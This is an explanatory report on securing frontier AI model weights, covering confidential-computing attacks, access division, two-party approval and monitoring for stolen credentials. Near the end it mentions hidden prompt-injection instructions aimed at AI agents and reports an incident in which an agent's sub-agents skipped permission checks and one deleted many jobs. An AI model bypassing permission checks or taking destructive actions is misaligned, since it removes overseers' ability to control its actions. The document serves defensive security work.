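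Some chip flaws can be exploited without physical access. In February 2025, Google researchers reported that an administrator of a host machine could load altered microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, into several generations of AMD chips and undermine SEV-SNP. AMD issued a fix, and attestations show whether a machine has installed it, but a lab is safe from this flaw only if its key service rejects machines without the fix.

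The lab's own code is another risk. Attestation proves which software started but not that it is free of flaws. An inference server handles text from millions of strangers. An attacker who finds a flaw in it can run commands inside the protected environment, where the weights are readable. The attacker could then send the weights out hidden in the model's answers, so the lab would still need egress limits to slow the theft.

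The key service's list of approved software is a new target for attackers. Anyone who can add a fingerprint to it can have the data key sent to a program of their choice. If the list is stored in the cloud provider's KMS and the provider's administrators can edit it, those administrators regain much of the power that confidential computing was supposed to take away.

A lab also cannot fully verify a server with several AI chips. Yin and Wang point out that the host runs the switches that connect the chips. The lab can check the processor and each chip, but not the software that controls the switches or the routes they use. Asad and Grunseid say the chips encrypt the traffic between them, which should limit what a dishonest host could read.

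### What it costs in speed

Early versions of confidential computing were too slow or too small for large models. Nvidia has supported it since its Hopper chips, and the calculations themselves now run at almost full speed. In Yin and Wang's tests on the B300, a recent Nvidia chip, a standard calculation ran at 99.8 percent of its normal speed.

The delays occur because the processor and the AI chips have to encrypt what they send each other. Asad and Grunseid measured this with a simplified program that imitated a language model. Each step of text generation took 181 separate commands, and each command took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. The whole step took 2.4 times as long as usual. When they bundled the commands into one, the step took only 4 percent longer.

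Asad and Grunseid found that protection reduced a server's output on Nvidia's B200 chips by about 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software and 30 to 40 percent with standard software. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13 to 27 percent on the B300, but turning off a single scheduling option recovered more than half of the loss in one of their tests. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises "up to 98%" of unprotected performance, which is in line with Asad and Grunseid's best results.

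If a lab needs 100,000 chips to serve its users, a 3 percent loss means renting about 3,100 more, while a 27 percent loss means renting about 37,000 more. Both research teams work for companies in the confidential computing business, and Yin and Wang ran their main tests only once. But both teams attribute the delays to communication and reduced them by changing software, so a lab with good engineers can probably keep the loss near 3 percent.

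Protection reduces performance more during training. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13 percent on a single server with eight chips, but didn't test multiple servers together. Frontier training uses tens of thousands of chips, and Jain and colleagues note that Nvidia's protection doesn't cover the ordinary networks between racks. However, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends protection to a whole rack, treating its 72 AI chips as one unit, and it has entered production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. One rack has more than enough memory for a 2-terabyte model, so a lab could run it without sending weights outside the protected unit.

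Labs can already rent confidential computing, but using it across a whole service is harder. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it to the machines that answer users' prompts, but that the gap between demonstrations and working services is substantial. One difficulty is that the isolation also keeps out the lab's own staff. Confidential mode disables parts of Nvidia's tools for finding out why a program is slow, because their measurements could leak protected data. Security staff investigating an intrusion also can't directly read the machine's memory.

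### Three attacks on encrypted memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the memory encryption in Intel's and AMD's processors. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that an attacker puts between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Affected technology | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | The ability to redirect memory requests, and so read or replace protected data |
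| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | The machine's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and secret keys from programs in protected memory |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory, and new AI servers use DDR5.

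KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the attack leaves no trace. The interposer can also behave normally until the attacker switches it on (The Hacker News, 2025), so someone could install it long before using it.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap's passive interposer from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. In under 45 minutes, they obtained a key for forging attestations, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review on an online research forum.

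The same universities then extended the attack to DDR5. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, say earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated signal analyser. The attacker must also control the server's operating system. After setup, the attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

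WireTap and TEE.fail work because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way. An attacker who can't read the data can still see when it repeats. For example, a program that signs a message may use a secret number to choose a series of entries from a small table. The attacker first learns what each entry looks like when encrypted, then watches which ones the program reads. The order of the entries reveals the secret number, which the attacker can use to calculate the signing key.

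Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version uses simpler encryption so that it can protect up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix current processors with a microcode update.

### What a stolen attestation key allows

An attestation key is similar to an identity provider's signing key. With a key from one genuine Intel machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign a false attestation for any software on any computer. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting a genuine attestation from someone else's AI chip. They could then run AI programs with no protection while a remote user believed the programs were protected, even though they hadn't broken the chip itself. One of their targets was dstack, software from Phala Network, where Yin and Wang work.

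A state could buy a server of the right type and extract its attestation key, since owning the machine would give it physical access and control of the operating system. To steal a model, it would still need the encrypted weights and a credential that the lab's key service accepts. If it had both, it could use the extracted key to forge an attestation and obtain the data key.

A lab can prevent this by keeping a list of processors it knows are in secure buildings and accepting attestations only from those. A key from a server bought elsewhere is then useless. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, or checks on a machine's location, and say that several blockchain projects are introducing them. The lab has to update its list whenever the cloud provider replaces a processor, which is tedious but cheap compared with the value of the weights.

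If a state can reach one of the approved machines, it may not need the attestation key. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a blockchain program's own secret key directly from protected memory. The same method might work on the key that a lab's virtual machine uses to receive the data key, though nobody has publicly demonstrated this.

### Is physical access really out of scope?

Intel and AMD accept that the attacks work but don't regard them as failures of their products. Intel maintains in a customer notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that its technology isn't meant to stop such physical attacks. AMD gives the same reason for not planning any mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel's affected processors include the Xeon 6 family, which ran the servers in both teams' speed tests.

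This is a reasonable position if the attacker is a hacker on another continent who has stolen an administrator's password, because that hacker can't put a circuit board into a server. But it weakens the claim that confidential computing protects customers from the cloud provider, since customers still have to trust the provider's guards, technicians and suppliers.

A frontier lab's threat model has to include physical access to its servers. KU Leuven names data centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server's motherboard. A state can recruit a technician or pressure a provider. It can also tamper with equipment during delivery, as the NSA did with network hardware.

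Even so, none of these attacks is easy in a well-run data centre. TEE.fail requires both control of the operating system and an interposer in the same server. A technician usually has only physical access and a remote hacker controls only the software, so a state would have to coordinate the two. Battering RAM is better suited to tampering with hardware during delivery because its interposer can lie dormant, but the published version doesn't work on DDR5 servers. A state could presumably develop better tools than university researchers with small budgets.

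Confidential computing is therefore most valuable against a state that has broken into the cloud provider remotely, which is also the best publicly documented kind of intrusion. It protects much less against a state with people inside the data center.

### CloakLM: scattering the weights

*CloakLM* makes almost the opposite assumption about what to trust. Jain and colleagues trust the server's operating system, drivers and AI software, but not the hardware around it. Their attacker might tap the connection between the processor and an AI chip, or use another machine to read the chip's memory. The attacker gets the raw numbers without any record of where each part of the model begins. The missing record is usually little obstacle, because AI software stores a model's layers in order and in large unbroken blocks.

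CloakLM breaks up that order by loading the layers in a random sequence and scattering their weights across memory in 2-megabyte pages, which it can rearrange from time to time. It also fills the idle connection with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data through it. CloakLM takes about 300 lines of code and needs no special hardware.

Jain and colleagues built CloakLM and tested it against attacks from earlier research. On an unprotected server, they copied the chip's memory and reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they couldn't reconstruct 64 megabytes in the same time. They found no measurable slowdown in the model's answers when the pages were rearranged rarely. The extra traffic added 9 seconds to the loading time of a model with 8 billion weights and 35 seconds for one with 30 billion. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights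 would take roughly 20 minutes longer to load through one connection, and less through several at once.

These tests are very different from a state trying to steal a frontier model. The researchers used L40S chips, much less powerful than the ones frontier labs use. They also only simulated the tap on the connection, and their target in that test was a small image classifier.

The scattered weights are also still readable, which is a bigger problem. A 2-terabyte model would fill about a million pages, too many to put in order by trying every possibility. But a thief might be able to sort them by statistical patterns in the weights, much as Brown and colleagues realigned the altered pieces of one layer. A state could also spend years sorting the pages instead of eight hours.

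Jain and colleagues want CloakLM to make reconstructing the weights as expensive for a thief as training a new model, but their tests are too short to show that it would. They don't claim that it keeps the weights secret. Its overhead is low enough to make it worth adding as an obstacle, but it doesn't help if the attacker controls the host software, which is the case confidential computing is designed for.

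### A sealed device for the whole model

An HSM holds the root key but not the weights. Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module that would keep the weights inside a tamper-resistant device and run the entire model there. It would accept prompts and return answers but have no command for reading out the weights.

The module would have no operating system or host software for an intruder to take over. Its chip would perform only the operations a language model needs, and the weights would be in a separate memory that the chip could write only once. Gekker and colleagues hope that a chip this simple would let engineers prove mathematically that certain kinds of leak are impossible. Such proofs are probably impractical for ordinary processors, which have billions of transistors and many more functions.

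Nobody has built a secure weight module. An ordinary HSM contains a fairly simple chip, but this device would need the computing power of a full AI accelerator. A B200 gives off about a kilowatt of heat, which would have to get out through a tamper-resistant enclosure. A 2-terabyte model would also fill the memory of at least 11 such chips, so the modules would have to work together securely.

The current standard for tamper resistance, FIPS 140-3, wasn't written specifically to address state attackers. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that developing resistance to such attackers would take 18 months to four years. They expect a complete module to be several years from production, and suggest aiming for a performance loss under 10 percent. A chip designed around today's models might also be unable to run a lab's next one.

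The module would protect only the weights inside it. Researchers who want to modify a model or study its internals need more access than a device that only answers prompts can give, so their copies would have to stay on ordinary machines. The module also wouldn't prevent distillation, which Gekker and colleagues treat as an unsolved problem.

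## How can access be divided so that no single credential is enough?

Most copies of a frontier model's weights are on ordinary machines, where a person or program with the right credential can read them. A lab can't prevent every credential theft, but it can divide access so that one stolen credential exposes very little. Several measures help, each stopping a different kind of theft.

### Fewer permissions, for less time

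Under the principle of least privilege, each person, device and program gets only the permissions its work requires. If an engineer who maintains the billing system can't read weights, neither can someone who steals that engineer's password. RAND asks for this even at SL1, where a few standard roles such as engineering and human resources are enough. At SL2, the security team also has to track who has access to what and frequently remove permissions that people no longer need. Midnight Blizzard reached Microsoft's executive email through an old test application whose permissions nobody had removed.

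A lab's list of people who can reach the weights also has to include every administrator who can edit the access rules, even those whose own permissions don't cover the weights.

Temporary permissions reduce the time in which a stolen account is useful. An engineer requests access when a task requires it, and the system revokes that access afterwards. If the engineer works with weights for two hours a week, a thief who breaks into the account at a random moment has about a 1.2 percent chance of finding the permission active. But the thief can wait in the account until the engineer next requests access, so the lab still has to find intruders quickly.

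### Credentials that a thief can't reuse

A fake login page can collect a password and the six-digit code from someone's phone, then pass both to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant login prevents this with a hardware security key. The key signs a random challenge together with the address of the website in the browser, and the real site rejects any signature that contains another address. In 2022, attackers used text messages to lure employees of two internet companies, Twilio and Cloudflare, to fake login pages. They got into Twilio. Three Cloudflare employees also typed in their passwords, but the attackers couldn't log in without the employees' hardware keys.

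An attacker can still steal the token that the engineer receives after logging in, as Microsoft believes Storm-0558 did to the Affirmed Networks engineer. Binding the token to the engineer's laptop makes it useless on another machine. The laptop creates a private key inside a security chip that won't release it, and the identity provider puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the token. The laptop then signs each request with the private key, which a thief with only the token can't do. Device binding doesn't stop malware that stays on the laptop from getting the chip to sign requests. It also doesn't stop someone who has the identity provider's signing key, because they can forge a token for their own device.

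Programs can't press a button on a hardware key, so developers have often given them stored API keys, which end up in settings, logs and support emails. A workload identity removes the need for a stored key. The program exchanges a signed token from the cloud platform for a second token that opens only the services it needs and often expires within an hour. Cursor's attacker began with credentials in records that were mostly from 2025, and tokens like these would have expired long before the attack. However, an intruder who controls the running machine can keep requesting new tokens.

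*Real-time cyber safeguards* requires organisations in Anthropic's Defense Access tier to replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they can't use long-lived keys. These rules apply to customers and don't show how Anthropic's own software logs in.

### Separate networks and accounts

Segmentation divides a lab's systems so that a break-in at one doesn't lead straight to the rest. A lab might have one network for research, another for the production servers that handle customer requests, and a third for business systems such as email and payroll. Firewalls block most connections between the networks, and each network has its own cloud accounts and permissions. If an employee opens a malicious attachment on the business network, the attacker may then get salary data without being able to reach the model weights.

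A lab needs separate cloud accounts as well as separate networks, because an attacker with a valid token can often reach a cloud's control plane from anywhere on the internet. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes rules that reject operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. A thief would then need access to an approved network as well as the credential. Anthropic also blocks anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter, which should make it harder for an attacker to copy them to their own account on the same cloud.

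### Two people for one request

Two-party authorisation means one person's stolen account isn't enough to reach the weights. According to Anthropic's May 2025 report, an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of compromising each of two approvers' accounts, and that compromising one doesn't make compromising the other more likely. The chance of compromising both is 5 percent of 5 percent, or 0.25 percent, a twentieth of the risk with one approver.

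That figure assumes the lab has named two particular approvers. If any two of 20 authorised staff can approve a request, the attacker needs any two of their accounts, and the chance rises to about 26 percent. With 100 authorised staff, it is about 96 percent. A lab therefore needs a small group of approvers, or a fixed approver for each kind of request.

The second person also has to read the request. Anthropic found that its employees' checks on commands from its coding agent were weak against even simple disguises of harmful commands, probably because almost every command they saw was harmless. Someone who approves 50 genuine access requests a week may well become just as careless.

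Inference servers start too often for a person to approve each request to read weights, but a lab can require two people to approve changes to the code those servers run. RAND recommends this at SL3 and warns against ways around the rule, such as a "force submit" button. At SL4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours between a proposed change and its approval, because an attacker who controlled several employees' devices could otherwise propose and approve a malicious change overnight.

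### What the separate parts still share

Now suppose that both approvers log in through the same identity provider, which the attacker has a 1 percent chance of compromising. An attacker who controls the provider can pose as both approvers. In the other 99 percent of cases, the attacker still has a 0.25 percent chance of getting both accounts. The total risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025, or about 1.25 percent, which is five times the risk without the shared provider.

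| Arrangement | Chance that the attacker can give every approval |
|---|---|
| Two approvers, no risk from the identity provider | 0.25% |
| Two approvers, one shared provider | 1.25% |
| Three approvers, one shared provider | 1.01% |
| Two approvers, each with a separate provider | 0.35% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why adding approvers soon stops helping much. A third approver removes less than a fifth of the risk, while a second identity provider removes more than two-thirds. Running two providers is more work, and some employees will dislike having two logins. It takes less work to have each approver sign the request with a hardware key and have the service that guards the weights check the signatures against its own list, much like quorum approval in an HSM. An attacker who controlled the identity provider would then have to change that list too.

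Segmentation can fail for the same reason. If the same administrator manages three networks, one stolen credential opens them all, even if each has its own firewall and cloud account. If the networks share a sign-on system, an attacker who can forge its tokens can enter every network. It's easier to overlook a shared build pipeline, the automated system that turns source code into running programs and installs them. Someone who can tamper with it can put malicious code in both research and production without attacking either firewall, because both networks install the programs it builds.

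RAND cites the 2022 breach of Okta, a shared login provider for thousands of companies. The hacking group Lapsus$ got in through an outside vendor with access to Okta's systems. Okta later concluded that the intruders had reached only two customers, not the 366 that RAND reports, which was Okta's early count of those who might be affected. Still, a single vendor had put hundreds of otherwise separate companies at risk.

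RAND defines an independent layer as one that should remain secure even if every other layer has failed, and it wants testers to attack each layer separately. If one layer fails its test, the whole system fails. A lab could begin by assuming that an attacker controls its identity provider, then list what would still keep that attacker from the weights.

### Fewer copies and narrower interfaces

Every extra copy of the weights needs its own permissions, so RAND's SL3 allows only a small number of centrally managed storage locations. Researchers can't make copies for themselves. At most 20 people can copy the full weights, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

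Nobody at SL3 can simply open the weights file either, including people with permission to work on the model. They have to use one of three kinds of interface:

| Interface | What a researcher can do | What keeps the weights inside |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed functions | Get the model's answers, or train it further through a few fixed operations | The security team has checked that the functions are hard to abuse for copying |
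| Limited output (at most 100 people) | Run any code next to the weights | A cap on how much data comes out |
| Isolated network (at most 50 people) | Work freely with the weights | No outside connections, and nobody can carry storage devices in or out |

Safe functions are hard to design. Even if a function returns only one weight per call, an attacker can collect a trillion weights by calling it a trillion times.

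For the second interface, RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher per month. One researcher would need more than ten years to take out a 125-gigabyte compressed model. But RAND suggests allowing up to 50 such accounts, and an attacker who controlled all of them could take out the model in two and a half months. The lab therefore has to cap the total as well. RAND's example is a cap of 1 percent of the weights' size per year, which for a 2-terabyte model is 20 gigabytes, compared with the 600 gigabytes that 50 full quotas would allow.

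### What labs promise and what they describe

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, as it stood in May 2025, committed the company to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard described only in general terms how Anthropic expected to manage and minimise access. Anthropic then chose two-party control as one of its measures.

In February 2026, Anthropic called the lists of required controls in its earlier policies "overly rigid". It kept the ASL-3 goals and described ten controls it was using, including two-party approval, hardware keys, network segmentation, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and a rule that only approved company devices can log in to systems with weights. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* says that a separate compliance framework from December 2025 also covers protecting weights.

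The ten controls appear again in the company's next risk report, according to a commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. It has good reason to hide the exceptions from attackers, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking whether, for example, the two-party rule covers every copy of the weights.

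ASL-3 also doesn't cover theft by insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. That group includes the people who use the two-party system, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the system would stop a user determined to steal a model.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that since April 2026 the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, but it doesn't give numbers. The company also made its internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. This work began almost a year after Anthropic announced two-party control, so the earlier rule had probably left some standing access in place, perhaps for software.

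In December 2025, OpenAI said it relied on access controls, infrastructure hardening, egress controls and monitoring, according to Pakistan Today's *OpenAI warns upcoming AI models may pose high cybersecurity risk* (2025). In its 2024 account, OpenAI was more specific, saying that researchers needed time-limited approval from more than one person. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with California's AI law and the EU's code of practice. Such a framework makes it easier to hold a company to its commitments, but it isn't evidence that a particular control works.

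### What strict separation costs research

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab cuts this number aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights, so such software fits none of the three interfaces. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that wants to make SL5 possible for US labs, said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation used in secret government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs".

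The labs' own statements don show how much access limits alone disrupt work. In May 2025 Anthropic said that its new checks on code changes had not significantly slowed its engineers. Its 2026 effort was much more disruptive. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers temporarily left model training to help, and product teams paused most new features. The disruption was largely temporary, as most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work by early summer. The effort also included much more than tightening access to weights.

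In August 2026, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for its research, paused some training for two weeks, and put its largest planned run on hold. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* attributes the delays to a recent security incident and the hacking abilities of an upcoming model, not to the burden of access rules.

RAND replies that narrow interfaces can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity, because most employees need a model's answers but not its individual weights. Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical staff, and approvals take half an hour a day for everyone with direct access. The lab loses 500 hours of work a day if all 1,000 have direct access, but only 25 if 950 of them can use reviewed functions instead. RAND's recommendations also focus on large trained models, so researchers can still test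 ideas on small ones without these restrictions.

This reply is convincing for most staff but weaker for people who study a model's internals, since they often don't know in advance which numbers they will need. They would have to work within an output quota or in an isolated room. Someone also has to build and maintain the interfaces, and RAND says the output-limited ones may need further development so that researchers don't use up their quotas by accident.

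### AI agents that hold credentials

RAND's limits of 20, 50 and 100 apply to people, but labs now also give credentials to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. If 50 researchers with access to weights each run 20 agents under their own accounts, 1,000 agents share access that the lab intended for 50 people. Each agent is another place a credential could leak from. An attacker may also be able to misuse an agent's access without stealing a credential, by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In August 2026 Anthropic said that its internal use of agents had reached a scale that traditional access and monitoring methods weren't built for.

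An incident in Anthropic's August risk report shows how permissions can spread. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the sub-agents only because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely block such a bypass.

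*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* describes least agency, a principle that extends least privilege to agents by limiting what an agent can do once it has access and setting how closely a person watches it. A lab could give every agent its own short-lived identity, with fewer permissions than the employee who started the agent, and end that identity when the task ends. Any sub-agent would get a subset of those permissions. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* recommends giving agents to a small group of users first and widening access only after watching how the agents behave. It compares an agent that departs from its user's intentions to an insider attack, and cites a survey in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident.

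The experts interviewed by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third among priorities in AI security, one place above confidential computing.

Agents also complicate two-party authorisation. If one agent requests access and another approves it, both may run on the same model, and the same hidden instructions might fool them both. The shared model is then a common weakness, like a shared identity provider. Anthropic already uses Claude both to write code and to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. This can save time on minor updates, but a person should give the second approval for access to weights.

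## Can monitoring catch a stolen or forged credential?

Dividing access limits what an intruder can do with one credential, but the lab still has to notice that someone is misusing it. Cloud platforms log what each account does, and security teams search those logs for signs of misuse. Failed logins and refused requests are easy to find. An intruder with a valid credential may cause neither, and the log then shows only an employee opening a file they have permission to open.

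### How the State Department caught Storm-0558

The State Department's security team had dealt with suspicious access to mailboxes for three years before the 2023 intrusion, and had written its own alert for it, known as "Big Yellow Taxi". According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the alert used Microsoft's MailItemsAccessed log, which recorded which applications opened which mailboxes. The team listed the applications that normally did this and how each one behaved, and the alert went off when something didn't fit the pattern. Storm-0558's forged tokens passed Microsoft's checks, but CISA later re-enacted the intrusion and concluded that the group couldn't have read the mail without leaving entries in this log.

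State's team first noticed something odd on Thursday 15 June 2023, and the alert went off several times the next day. The activity could have been normal, and the alert had produced false alarms before. The team rated the event as moderate, but investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft that Friday. By Monday it knew that an intruder had accessed six accounts. It later found that the intruder had accessed six more between 21 and 24 June, during the investigation. The team could detect the intrusion but had to rely on Microsoft to cancel the key.

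### The dispute over paid logs

The State Department had this log because it had bought G5, Microsoft's top government licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had it. CISA and the FBI said in July 2023 that they knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion, according to the technology site btw.media.

Microsoft switched on the log for the victims it identified, but it couldn't supply entries from before it did so. It first told the Commerce Department that the group's access to the department's mail began on 21 June. Other records that Microsoft later handed over showed access from 6 June.

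In 2023, the list price of Microsoft's top licence for companies was $57 per user a month, and the next one down was $36. An organisation with 10,000 employees would have paid about $2.5 million a year more for the top licence, though that also bought many other features. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Relents, Offers Free Critical Logging to All 365 Customers* reported that critics accused Microsoft of charging a "logging tax". TechTarget's *Microsoft to expand free cloud logging following recent hacks* names Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director, among those who pressed for free access. btw.media accepts that a provider can charge for analysis and long storage, but not for the basic evidence that somebody has read a customer's data. That seems right to me, especially when the provider's own mistake let the intruder in.

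Microsoft gave in on 19 July 2023, eight days after it disclosed the intrusion. It promised standard customers the mailbox log and about 30 other types of log, and doubled the default storage time from 90 to 180 days. The change reached customers gradually. In February 2024, after a six-month pilot, CISA announced that all federal agencies using Microsoft's audit service would get the expanded logs, whatever their licence. Customers still had to switch on the logs of users' searches, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities*.

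Free logs would have given most victims evidence afterwards, but probably no warning. The Board heard that few organisations analysed the mailbox log in detail because it was so large, and smaller ones would struggle to do so.

Logs also weren't kept long enough. Microsoft advised customers to check their logs back to April 2021, but an analyst quoted by Foley (2023) said that customers on the cheaper licence could see logs back only to June 2023, and those on the expensive one only to September 2022. The Board wants providers to log all access to customers' business data, including the provider's own access, and to keep those logs for at least six months at no extra charge, though six months of logs wouldn't have reached back to 2021 either.

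### Checking tokens, behaviour and keys

The most direct way to catch a forged token is to look it up in a record of the tokens the provider has issued, as Google does. At 100 million token uses a day, that takes about 1,200 lookups a second on average, which is manageable for a large cloud. A service that finds no entry can refuse the token immediately. A provider can also check afterwards by comparing the logs of tokens its services accepted with the logs of tokens it issued. In June 2023, Microsoft's analysts noticed that the mail system had accepted tokens that didn't appear in the identity system's logs, according to btw.media. An automatic comparison might have revealed this in May. The record has to be kept where someone who can steal the signing key can't change it, or they could add an entry for every token they forge.

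A stolen token passes this check because the identity provider issued it. To catch the thief, the security team can look for logins from unusual places or devices, or for unusual amounts of data being transferred. If an engineer's account logs in from San Francisco and half an hour later from Frankfurt, someone else is probably using it, unless the engineer is using software that disguises their location. In late 2020, security staff at FireEye noticed that an employee's account had a second phone registered for logging in. They called the employee, who knew nothing about it, and the investigation that followed uncovered the SolarWinds campaign.

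Careful attackers try to look ordinary. Storm-0558 sometimes worked through servers near its victims, and Midnight Blizzard used home internet addresses. The amount of data is harder to hide when the target is a 2-terabyte file of model weights. If a billing clerk's account reads the whole file, an alarm should go off at once. But an inference server reads the whole file every time it starts, so an intruder who controls one may look normal until they start sending the weights out.

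A decoy credential is a key or password that no one has any reason to use. The security team puts it where an intruder is likely to search, such as old support emails or a program's settings. It opens nothing, but any attempt to use it sends an alert with the time and the caller's address. In April 2025, an attacker copied secrets from the automated build system of Grafana Labs, a software company, and set off an alert by trying one that was a decoy. Such alerts are rarely false, though staff who test every password they find can cause some. Decoys don't help against an attacker who already has everything they need. Storm-0558 could forge a token for any mailbox, so it had little reason to try a password it found.

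After Microsoft cancelled its signing key, the group kept trying to use it. Those attempts helped Microsoft work out which accounts the group was after.

A lab's KMS can also log every operation on every key. Suppose the lab's control plane started 1,000 inference servers today, but the KMS unwrapped the data key for the weights 1,001 times. A restart or a network error may explain the difference, but the lab should check. The comparison can reveal an extra request whether it came from a forged token, a stolen one or an employee. It can't detect someone reading the weights from a server's memory, or decrypting a file with a data key they copied earlier.

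The Board recommends logging all access to signing keys, analysing those logs continuously, and keeping them for two years after each key expires. It suggests ten years or more for some of the most valuable logs. A log with 100 million one-kilobyte entries a day would grow by about 37 terabytes a year. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing ten years of it would cost about $7,300 a month. Searching it would cost more, but the price of storage does not justify Microsoft's lack of any record of how its key was stolen.

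An intruder with administrator rights may be able to switch logging off. In August 2022 Mandiant reported that APT29 had disabled Microsoft's premium audit service on accounts in a victim's tenant before collecting their email. The State Department's alert later came from the same service. A lab should therefore send a copy of its logs to a separate account with different administrators, in storage where nothing can be deleted before a set date. An attacker can still stop new entries from arriving, so the lab should also set an alarm that goes off when they stop.

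| Method | Forged token | Stolen token | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of issued tokens | Yes, unless the thief can change the record | No | No |
| Unusual place, device or volume | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes, mainly by volume |
| Decoy credentials | Only if the attacker tries one | Only if the attacker tries one | Only if the insider doesn't know about them |
| Log of key operations | If the attacker requests a key that no known job needs | Same | Same |

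An employee whose job is to copy weights to new servers is the hardest person to catch, because their logs should show them copying weights. Requiring a second person's approval is likely to help more in this case than any alarm.

### A thousand false alarms a day

If a platform handles 100 million token uses a day and its alarm wrongly flags only 0.001 percent of the legitimate ones, it still produces 1,000 false alerts a day. If attackers trigger another five, only one alert in 201 is real. Checking them all at 15 minutes each takes about 250 hours, a full day's work for more than 30 analysts. Analysts who almost never find anything are likely to become careless, like someone who approves access requests all week. The State Department's team did well to investigate a moderate alert that had been wrong before.

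Grouping alerts by account reduces the analysts' work, because one intruder or one faulty program may cause hundreds of alerts. The platform could also require a second, independent warning sign before sending an alert to analysts. If only 1 percent of false alerts also show that sign, the analysts will have ten false alerts a day to check instead of 1,000. But if the second sign appears in only 80 percent of real attacks, they will miss one in five.

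A lab can do better by concentrating on the few actions that matter most. If 10,000 of the 100 million daily token uses involve the weights, the same alarm gives one false alert every ten days among those uses. The security team then has time to phone the account's owner after every alert.

### Why Uber's alerts stayed silent

In October 2026, an intruder accessed driving licence data in a storage area that Uber's cloud security team was responsible for. Delgado (2026), in *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor*, quotes Uber as saying the team received no alert "because the unauthorized third party used valid credentials." Uber learned of the theft only from the vendor, and the investigation did not establish until 13 October that the intruder had used the credentials to read Uber's data, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle.

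Uber's explanation is probably accurate, but it is a weak defence. Intruders' most common tools include valid credentials, and the State Department's alert caught people whose tokens looked valid to Microsoft. Delgado recommends alerts for when someone uses a vendor's credentials from a new place, at an unusual volume, or on data the vendor doesn't normally touch. These alerts should work better for a vendor's software than for an employee, since software tends to do the same job from the same machines every day.

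Uber hasn't said whether it had such alerts. If the intruder worked from the vendor's own machines and read the images at the usual pace, the alerts might not have gone off either. The damage was limited mainly because the credentials didn't give access to any of Uber's other systems.

### When the alarm comes too late

A lab can't change weights that a thief has already copied, whereas a company can make users replace stolen passwords. Cancelling the stolen credential at that point protects only the files the thief hasn't taken. The lab can still find out how the intruder got in, warn the government and other labs, and prepare for people to misuse a copy that lacks the usual safeguards.

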